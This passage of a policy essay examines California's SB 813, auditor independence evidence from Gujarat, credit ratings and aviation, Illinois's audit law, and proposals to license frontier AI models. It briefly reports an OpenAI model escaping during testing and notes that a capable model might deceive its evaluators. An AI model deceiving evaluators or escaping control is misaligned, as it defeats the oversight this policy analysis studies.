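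Under the amended bill, a new state commission would approve the private bodies, renamed independent verification organizations (IVOs). Commission members could not work for AI companies or own shares in them, except through funds. Each IVO would still write its own definition of acceptable risk, with measurable targets, and the commission could not edit its plan. The commission would also recommend safety requirements for the AI that state agencies buy. TechNet now complained, fairly, that the framework "lacks clear incentives", since participation was voluntary and the amendments had removed the main reward for it. The Senate passed the bill 31-7 on January 27.

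The next rewrite, in June, changed who would set the standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a seven-member commission would write two sets of voluntary standards, one for testing whether an AI system complied with state law and another for IVOs to test whether it went well beyond the legal minimum. This was closer to Hadfield and Clark's model, because a public body would decide what counted as safe. The bill also now reserved two of the seven seats for businesses that develop or use AI.

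Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, offered its support if the legislature could appoint some of the members. McNerney agreed to let the Assembly Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee choose one each. The bill no longer contained a liability shield, so the remaining objections were to new standards. The Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet warned that each state would develop its own idea of best practice, and that companies might be unable to satisfy them all.

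The July version added a clause about lawsuits over harm from an AI system. The fact that an audit had taken place under one of the state's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court could consider the audit but would not have to presume anything from it.

By August 24, legislators had removed the commission and both sets of standards from the bill. According to the legislative analyses in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the commission's ongoing cost would probably have been tens of millions of dollars. The state's Department of Technology also feared that the commission would overlap with work already under way on SB 53. On August 26, legislators also relaxed the rules on independence. The August 24 text barred an IVO from depending financially on the company it assessed. The final text lets an IVO take payment from that company at market rates, provided that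 the payment doesn't depend on the result.

| Version | Who approves the private bodies | Who sets safety standards for AI | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Each private body | Defeats the claim unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Attorney General, who also sets minimum requirements for plans | Each private body | Court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, until it sees contrary evidence |
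| January 2026 | A new commission | Each private body | None stated |
| July 2026 | A seven-member commission and its parent agency | The commission | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |
| Law of September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | No state body has to write any | Same as July 2026 |

On August 30 the Assembly passed the bill 67-6 and the Senate accepted the changes 39-0, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), though the bill's action history gives the Senate vote as 37-0. Anthropic, Encode and Fathom were the final registered supporters. The only registered opponent was the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies. Newsom signed the bill on September 9.

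### What the law requires

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how evaluators can apply to become IVOs, what qualifications they need and when they lose their status. An IVO must be able to assess the risks of an AI system, employ people with enough technical expertise and manage its conflicts of interest. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature.

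The law does not require any developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit. Unlike the 2025 drafts, it does not require the state to approve any IVOs. It also does not require the agency to write safety standards for models. The agency must consider existing standards, but mainly to decide which evaluators are qualified, so California will have a way to judge evaluators before it has decided what makes a frontier model safe.

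*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, correctly calls the framework voluntary. It also says that the law takes effect on January 1 and establishes IVOs, which could suggest that evaluations will begin soon. If the agency uses all the time it has, nobody will become an IVO before 2028. An IVO's first annual report is due no sooner than 12 months after its approval, so the legislature might not see one until 2029, which is a long wait given how fast AI is developing.

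The law would change very little in the pathogen case. The developer could release its model without an outside evaluation, and the families could still sue. Any relevant audit would be one more piece of evidence, which is almost exactly how the Consumer Attorneys said courts already worked in 2025.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An early draft on LegiPlex was narrower, covering only audits that a state statute required. When the Assembly voted on SB 813, no California statute required AI audits.

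The two laws deal with different kinds of checking. SB 813 defines an audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, while an IVO has the expertise to assess the risks of the AI system itself. Anthropic supported SB 813 for this reason, and said qualified evaluators could "check the homework" of developers. An audit might confirm that the company in the pathogen case had a procedure for testing its safeguards, but an IVO could try to bypass those safeguards. The clause on lawsuits mentions only audits, so it isn't clear whether a court would treat an IVO's assessment the same way.

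Other states have moved cautiously too. Connecticut has a pilot programme, Virginia chose a study, and TechNet's July 2026 letter also mentions an IVO proposal in Ohio. Illinois has gone further in one respect. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits.

### What did the shield cost, and what incentive is left?

The shield seems to have lost the bill more support than it gained. It united plaintiffs' lawyers and consumer advocates against the bill without winning over the main business groups. By July 2026, the bill had no shield, and the Consumer Attorneys and the three public interest groups were no longer listed as opponents. Oakland Privacy and Mothers Against Media Addiction had joined the supporters.

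But the later votes show that the bill had political problems besides the shield. Seven senators voted against the January version, which had no liability protection, and most of them voted for the final one. The removal of the commission and its standards probably mattered more to them. SB 813 won almost unanimous support only after it no longer included either legal protection for developers or new state standards. This is one bill in a state where plaintiffs' lawyers are well organised, so a shield might do better in another state or in Congress. A narrower shield like Ball's might also have met less resistance than the March draft.

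Without the shield, developers have much less reason to seek verification. In the earlier example, a full safe harbor made it worth paying $25 million for certification to avoid $30 million a year in misuse claims. Under the enacted law, an audit at that price would have to reduce the developer's expected losses from those claims by more than 83% for the savings to cover its price. An audit is very unlikely to do that, because a jury is free to reject the evidence it provides.

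An audit could even make a lawsuit harder to defend. The law makes the fact of an audit relevant, whether or not the developer passed, and a bad report could help the victims. The Business Software Alliance had the opposite worry, that courts would start to expect audits and treat companies without them as careless. If that happened, the threat of liability, rather than protection against it, would give developers a stronger incentive to seek audits. The law provides only that failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

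The other possible reward is trust, which the Judiciary Committee's staff suggested in 2025 might be enough because customers and government buyers could prefer certified systems. Fathom similarly argued that verified companies would gain a market advantage. But this incentive is weak for dangers that fall mostly on people other than the buyers, which is also a problem for Brundage's hope that customers will demand audits. The final law also gives up some of the value of official approval. It requires the agency to state publicly that it does not endorse any AI system, and it omits the plan for a commission to recommend requirements for government purchases.

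SB 813 may therefore matter most as preparation for compulsory checks. Legislators had removed audit requirements from several earlier AI bills, including SB 53, and the Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who could perform audits. SB 813 and AB 1405 start to supply those rules. In its letter, Anthropic called the law a "simple but important step" and said that more work was needed to require safeguards evaluated by independent experts. If California or Congress imposes such a requirement, as the Great American AI Act would have done for the largest developers, the state could have a list of qualified evaluators ready. Until then, the law gives developers little reason to hire an IVO unless they already want outside scrutiny.

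## Do private auditors stay honest when they depend on the firms they check?

Compulsory audits would give every developer a reason to hire an evaluator, but some would look for the most lenient one. Competition among auditors can raise or lower their standards, depending on who chooses them. A reputation for accuracy wins business when the people who rely on a report choose the auditor. But if the audited firm chooses, and outsiders can't easily tell a good report from a bad one, auditors may win more business by being known as lenient.

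Suppose an auditor makes $10 million a year in profit from one AI developer, and an unfavourable report would create a 50% chance of losing the contract. An unfavourable report would then cost the auditor an expected $5 million a year. If getting caught in a false report would cost it $40 million in lost business, it has a financial reason to be honest only when the chance of getting caught is above 12.5%. Ball's plan to revoke the licences of lax certifiers would increase the loss from getting caught, but it would not make false reports easier to detect.

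### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, a court order has required heavily polluting plants there to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the regulator, that covered 473 plants.

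The system already had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

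The researchers sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. For soot and dust, auditors had reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

At about half the plants, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the least accurate quarter of auditors getting 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half getting 52,500.

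The share of readings that falsely showed compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the result did not depend on the reform attracting more honest firms.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities over 70% of the time when they exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so for small violations. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a severe penalty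 was likely.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms only as a package, so they couldn't measure what each part contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. An assigned auditor with a guaranteed fee could still invent readings if nobody checked them, and with back-checks alone, auditors would still want to please the plants that might rehire them. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped.

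Gujarat's regulator reformed its system in 2015 to require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. It also adopted predetermined fees, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Both organisations have ties to the research, since the economists are J-PAL affiliates and 3ie helped pay for the trial. Gujarat also had an unusual history of courts monitoring its pollution control (3ie, 2019), so other places may not get the same results. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers doing the back-checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

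### Credit ratings, aircraft and electrical goods

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The federal commission that investigated the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Bad forecasts of house prices explain some of these downgrades, but there is also evidence of bias. Duflo and colleagues cite a study in which one rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more commercially minded team that rated them. In another study, the ratings of an agency paid by the companies it rated diverged further from those of an agency paid by investors when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

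Three large credit rating agencies dominated their market, and each had a valuable reputation to protect. Their example suggests that reputation alone may not keep a small group of AI auditors honest. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) calls credit ratings the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

In aviation, the people doing the checking can depend even more on the firm, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification work on its behalf. New flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A congressional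 investigation cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of responding Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf perceived potential undue pressure.

The FAA had relied on delegation for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation didn't make this failure inevitable. But the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it when a design change needed closer review. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the employees who do the delegated work at large manufacturers, and penalises managers who interfere with them.

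Product-safety laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories have worked better, even though manufacturers choose and pay them. US workplace rules require many kinds of electrical equipment to be certified by a federally recognised laboratory. To be recognised, a laboratory must be independent of the manufacturers and inspect factories after certifying their products.

The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial, but there are good reasons to expect these laboratories to be more honest than the rating agencies were. They test products against published standards, and a rival, an insurer or a regulator can buy the same product in a shop and repeat the test. They also have thousands of customers, so losing one does them little harm, whereas an auditor of frontier AI might have only two.

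### What AI auditors can see

An honest auditor also needs enough information to reach the right answer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. Such sources can't show whether a developer has softened or withheld a bad result, or how it uses models that it hasn't released. When developers share more, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also influence what the assessors test, when they test it and what they publish.

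Outside testing can still be useful. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. But frontier systems change so often that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want some continuous monitoring, and new reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At level 2, they see more confidential information and assess the company as a whole, including its internal use of models. They take less on trust at level 3, and at level 4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend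 level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

A higher level makes it harder for a developer to fool its auditor, but does less to stop an auditor that doesn't want to find problems. In Gujarat, the auditors were able to measure the pollution, but many reported false readings. Brundage and colleagues address this problem separately. They would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, impose cooling-off periods on people who move between auditing and industry, and standardise contracts so that developers couldn't shop for favourable terms. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

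The many co-authors include Ball, Ramakrishnan, Trout and Weil, who disagree about much else, although most co-authors did not have to endorse every claim. Some work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they may benefit if audits become common.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The yearly audits begin in 2028 and cover the same large developers as California's SB 53.

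The developer hires and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules stop a developer from openly buying a favourable report. But the Act doesn't prevent the developer from switching auditors the following year, so an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient.

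Its rules on access are much stronger. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets but could also make the auditor's work harder to check later.

The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the Act's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself. It can remove trade secrets and information that might threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Act guarantees only a redacted version even to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. A developer probably couldn't use redactions to hide that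 it failed an audit, but it might be able to hide the reasons.

In the pathogen case, suppose the developer's safety framework promises the $20 million safeguards, but the company never installs them. An honest auditor would report the violation, and the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Unless the fines added up to more than $20 million, the developer would save money by breaking its promise. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits might still persuade it to install the safeguards.

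### Which safeguards appear in AI proposals?

Several proposals go further than Illinois. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have made large developers hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have received the results and could have suspended or revoked an auditor's licence. Anthropic's framework from the same month would let evaluators publish their reviews, including any complaints about the developer's conduct, as long as they withheld confidential information. It also suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a pooled fund.

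| | Who hires and pays the auditor | What the auditor can see | What happens to a bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund | The plant's emissions, measured on site | Engineers repeat some tests, and inaccurate auditors earn less |
| Illinois Act | The developer | All reasonably necessary materials, under security rules | The Act sets no penalties for auditors |
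| Great American AI Act draft | The developer hires a licensed body | Unredacted materials, staff and records | CAISI can suspend or revoke its licence |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer engages an evaluator, possibly with public or pooled money | Unredacted risk reports and the most capable models | Government would explore licensing |
| Brundage and colleagues | Standard contract terms, with other ways of paying still to be worked out | Confidential material in proportion to the assurance level | An oversight body can revoke its accreditation |

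The most common safeguard in these proposals is access for auditors, while paying auditors from a common pool appears only as an option. Under the Illinois Act, the federal draft and Anthropic's framework, the developer hires its own auditor. The final version of California's SB 813 also lets approved evaluators take payment from the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues come closest to Gujarat's back-checks by recommending independent, publicly available research on audit quality. That would be useful, but researchers who only read the audit reports could miss an invented test result.

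A single evaluator would also stop developers from shopping around. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. No developer could replace it with a more lenient rival, but it would still depend on the industry for money. Nguyen and colleagues would fund the writing of standards only with non-industry money. They would also tie developers' funding to access in multiyear agreements, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one after a bad result.

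Making auditors liable for careless work is a less developed idea. In a letter about California's AB 1405, business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet said auditors should face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. They also called the current AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". Auditors facing large claims might leave the market or refuse risky developers. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow best practices, but they warn against creating a gap in liability.

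Making auditors liable to the victims of a catastrophe would do little to deter false reports, because most auditors would be even less able to pay the damages than the developers. A fine of several times the audit fee for a false report would be a more credible threat. A regulator could also impose the fine without waiting for a disaster, if it had another way to discover that the report was false.

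### Do the Gujarat results carry over to rare disasters?

False reports are much harder to detect when the harm is rare. Suppose only a catastrophe would expose the false report in the opening example, and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% a year. The auditor would expect to lose $200,000 by lying and $5 million by telling the truth.

Back-checks could help because they test the auditor's work without waiting for harm. A second team might try to bypass the same safeguards, or check whether the developer ran the tests it described. If the team repeated one audit in five, as in Gujarat, and caught half of the false reports among them, lying would cost the auditor $4 million in expectation, which is still not enough to deter it. But with only about five frontier developers, a regulator could check part of every audit. If it still caught half of the false reports, the expected cost of lying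 would rise to $20 million.

This works better for factual claims, such as whether a company installed a safeguard, than for judgments about how dangerous a model is. A pollution reading can be compared with a legal limit, but two good teams might honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If auditors earned bonuses for matching a second team's results, they might stick to familiar tests and stop looking for new dangers. Nguyen and colleagues say that frontier assessment is not a settled science, and they would certify a company's processes and monitoring instead of a model's results at one moment. Even an honest audit could miss a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for.

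Random assignment would also need some changes. An auditor might need months to learn how a frontier developer works, and few organisations are qualified to audit one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complex industries. A regulator could make each assignment last three years and forbid the developer to end it early. Illinois already plans to charge large developers the cost of running its Act, so its legislature could extend those fees to pay the auditors and the teams that check them.

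## How would a licence for frontier models work?

Licensing gives a government agency the power to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, whereas an auditor can only report the danger. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments already require permission for other high-risk activities, such as air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. They thought licensing would be justified for AI only if models could cause harm on a large scale and other rules seemed inadequate. They warned that it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

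In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he thinks it is time for binding rules. He says Anthropic had concentrated on transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take. It had also learned from its own voluntary safety rules that a fixed list of requirements can use up 95% of a company's compliance effort on things that hardly matter and still miss some of the biggest dangers. Then its Mythos Preview model showed that frontier AI poses real cybersecurity risks. Amodei now wants rules modelled on those of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks in any of four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

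A licence would be a large political step. Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the most demanding state bills had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

### From threshold to revocation

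A licensing law must first define who needs a licence. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) relies more on company size. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

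The computing power used to train a model is easy to check in advance, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. A threshold based on capabilities would be more accurate, but nobody knows a model's capabilities until someone has tested it. The law would therefore still need a simpler rule to decide which models to test.

The law must also specify when a developer needs permission. Drug regulators mainly control sales to the public, but Anderljung and colleagues feared that waiting until that stage would be too late for AI. Thieves could steal a model before its release, and companies use models internally or try them on small groups first. They suggested adding a licence for development, which might require strong security and a risk assessment before training. The United States already has rules of this kind for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold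 dangerous pathogens.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual route to licensing. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear plants do. Eventually they might need approval before training, as rocket operators do before a launch.

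A licence required only for public release would not have covered the OpenAI model that escaped during testing in July 2026. But an agency deciding whether to license a training run has no finished model to examine, so it can judge only the company's forecasts, security and plans. The best arrangement is probably one licence for the company to do frontier development and another for each major release, although this would add paperwork and more chances for delay.

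The tests would cover both what a model can do and how well people can control it. Control is harder to test, partly because a capable model might deceive its evaluators. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could demand a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The department's testers would try to defeat the model's safeguards as skilfully as a sophisticated attacker would. Anthropic would rely on independent evaluators at first, and perhaps on a government agency later. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, it suggests that agencies rate the evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases, much like the reform that worked in Gujarat.

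Someone then has to decide what counts as passing, and small differences in the standard can matter a lot. In the pathogen case, the $20 million package of safeguards left a 0.5% chance of a $10 billion disaster, and the $100 million package left a 0.4% chance. Suppose the release is worth $40 million to the developer and $60 million to everyone else. If the agency accepts a 0.5% risk, the developer buys the cheaper package and releases the model, for an expected net gain to society of $30 million. If the agency requires 0.4%, the developer doesn't release the model, because the safeguards would cost $100 million and the release is worth only $40 million to it. A stricter standard would make more sense if the possible harm were much larger.

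No current proposal contains a number like this. Anthropic's would let the agency act on a finding of "significant risk of catastrophic harm" after taking safeguards into account, and evaluators could easily disagree about what is significant. Anderljung and colleagues add the useful condition that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model makes harm much more likely than it would otherwise be, so a model that only repeats what is in standard biology textbooks would pass.

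The agency also needs a deadline for each review, and the law has to specify what happens if it misses one. Suppose developers submit 20 models in a year, one of them dangerous, and the agency finishes only 15 reviews on time. If unfinished reviews end in approval, there is a 25% chance that the dangerous model is released without a full review. If they end in refusal, the agency keeps five models off the market, at least four of which are safe. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests a time-limited extension as a compromise. The agency could also review the riskiest models first.

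After release, the developer would have to monitor the model and report serious incidents, within 15 days under Anthropic's framework. Companies often update their models, so the law must also specify which changes need a new review. Anthropic would require a new published assessment when a model is materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than anything the company has deployed, or when the company materially weakens the safeguards. An agency could use the same test to decide when a licence no longer covers a model.

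An agency might revoke a licence if the developer broke its conditions or someone discovered a new danger. Revoking it is fairly simple when the model runs only on the developer's servers, but customers who depend on the model would lose access too. Anthropic would therefore restrict models already in use only in extreme cases. Fines would be a more believable threat for smaller violations, as they would be against a lax certifier.

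### Why the power to block matters

A testing requirement becomes a licence when a bad result can stop the release. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no pass mark. It would ban developers from deploying a covered system unless they take part in the Energy Department's testing programme and hand over the information the department requests, but they could apparently still release a model that did badly in the tests. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise presents the bill as a requirement to disclose information before deployment.

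The ban also covers only access outside the developer's custody, so a company could keep using a system internally. Its duty to take part in the programme would still begin when it took steps to start a training run. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. If courts imposed only the minimum, a company earning $5 million a day from a model could pay the fine and still make money. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements. The bill is therefore a way to gather evidence for a licensing system, and a much milder step than the licensing body that the same two senators proposed in 2023.

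OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Amodei's essay, rejects the power to block a model's release. Once CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

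In the pathogen case, CAISI's testers might find the way around the safeguards and recommend the $20 million package. The developer could refuse, publish its reasons and release the model anyway. Doing so would embarrass the company and help the victims' families show that it had known of the danger and taken too little care, but they would still have to prove causation. The published findings would also have to be vague, since a detailed account of the weakness would help attackers.

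Khan concludes that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is more like a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule than a gate. She thinks that is enough for most of what the blueprint covers, but not for catastrophes, which neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo. The deadline rule makes the problem worse because it weakens the requirement most when the agency is busy.

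OpenAI wants several sources of expertise instead of a single gatekeeper, and an agency with no power to block models can't keep a useful one from the public by mistake or for political reasons. Khan accepts that this is a legitimate aim. Whether the agency should have that power depends mainly on how bad the worst outcome could be. Publicity and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make a developer listen to the agency if the worst outcome is a $100 million accident, but probably not if it is a $1 trillion catastrophe that the company could never pay for.

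Anthropic's framework includes the power to block releases, but it is weaker than the aviation rules to which it is compared. An aircraft design needs the FAA's approval before it can enter service, whereas a developer would not have to wait for approval under the options that Anthropic lists. The agency could act if the developer skipped a required report, the independent evaluation was inadequate, or either the developer or the evaluator found a significant catastrophic risk. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

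Evaluators would review the developer's latest risk report, which the developer would have to publish at least every six months. The framework does not clearly require a review before each release, so a dangerous model could be available for months before an outsider examined it. Amodei's essay describes a stricter system, in which models must be tested and the government blocks those that fail. To match it, Congress would have to require a completed evaluation before every major release.

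| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers that pass 10^25 operations and a revenue or spending threshold | Developers of the most capable models, with the threshold left open |
| Who tests | Energy Department | Independent evaluators, perhaps a government agency later | CAISI |
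| What can stop a release | Refusing to take part or withholding information | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Skipping the evaluation, but not a bad result |
| If the review is late | No deadline, and no requirement to wait for results | Release can go ahead unless the agency acts | Developer may release |
| Power over a dangerous model after release | None | Agency may seek limits on its use | None for CAISI |

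### What US law allows

A federal agency would need a new statute to license frontier models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that courts now expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of major economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used this principle to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher doubt that the Defense Production Act could support licensing, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict products.

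Export-control law is also a doubtful basis for licensing. The federal government apparently relied on it to restrict an Anthropic model in June 2026, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), days after a presidential order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that it is a stretch to treat online access to a model as an export of the technology, because users never receive its weights or code. A state could pass its own licensing law without showing that Congress had authorised it, but the constitutional protections for speech and fair procedure would still apply.

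Free speech is the most uncertain of these limits. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption software, and courts treated his source code as speech. Their decisions aren't binding today, but the digital rights group EFF argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train models, because engineers read and discuss them, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) and an essay in Lawfare also conclude that weights should not receive this protection.

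That seems right, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because people also use models to produce and receive words. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a chatbot's output is speech, even when it is disturbing. Mark and Scher agree that courts would probably protect output as an extension of the user's own speech. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either weights or outputs.

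If courts did treat a licence as a restriction on speech, whether they upheld it would depend partly on what the agency tested. The government needs only an important public purpose to justify a rule that applies regardless of content. Testing whether a model explains how to make a weapon involves judging content, so the government would need a compelling purpose and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that standard for biological weapons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid people from training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent.

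They expect some judges to find loss of control too speculative. A licence limited to a few well-documented dangers would therefore be easier to defend in court than a broad one. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes harm to economic competition and labour markets. These might be reasonable subjects for research, but refusing a licence because of them would be risky.

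A licensing system that restricts speech also needs procedural safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. That last rule could be a serious problem. Aviation and drug regulators make the company show that its product is safe, so doubt counts against approval. If the government had to justify refusing an AI licence, uncertainty about whether a model was dangerous would favour release. Courts would not require these safeguards if they found that the licensing rules applied regardless of content, but no court has ruled on that question.

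One of Anthropic's options would fit the stricter rules well. Under it, the agency would have to sue before imposing a remedy. In an emergency it could act temporarily without suing first, but a court would then have to uphold its decision. Anthropic also suggests limiting the agency to specified violations and making it treat equally capable models alike. The law professor Rozenshtein contrasts Amodei's call for protection against favouritism with the "standardless export letter" that Anthropic received in June.

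An AI developer would probably have a right to a hearing before the government revoked its licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. But courts let the government act before a hearing when the public is in immediate danger, as when it seizes spoiled food, and Mark and Scher expect courts to accept this for a dangerous model. Mark and Scher also recommend licences that expire unless the agency renews them, so that companies don't acquire a permanent right to operate.

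### The case for acting first, and the objections

The main argument for licensing is that it can prevent harm that nobody can reverse or pay for. In the earlier example, the threat of a lawsuit gave a $50 billion firm too little reason to buy a $3 million safeguard against a $1 trillion catastrophe. If an agency made the safeguard a condition of a release worth $40 million, the firm would buy it to avoid losing those profits now. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker because the firm would face damages only later and might never be able to pay them.

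Stopping a release is also more reliable than undoing one. A contributor to a publication by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) notes that action after release will sometimes fail, particularly with open-source models.

A licence review is worth its cost only if the risk is large enough. Suppose a review and the resulting delay cost $15 million, and the review prevents half of disasters. For a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the review prevents an expected $50 million of harm, well above its cost. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit falls to $50,000, far below the cost. So Anderljung and colleagues were right to want licences only for the most dangerous activities, and a system that covered every new chatbot would waste a lot of money.

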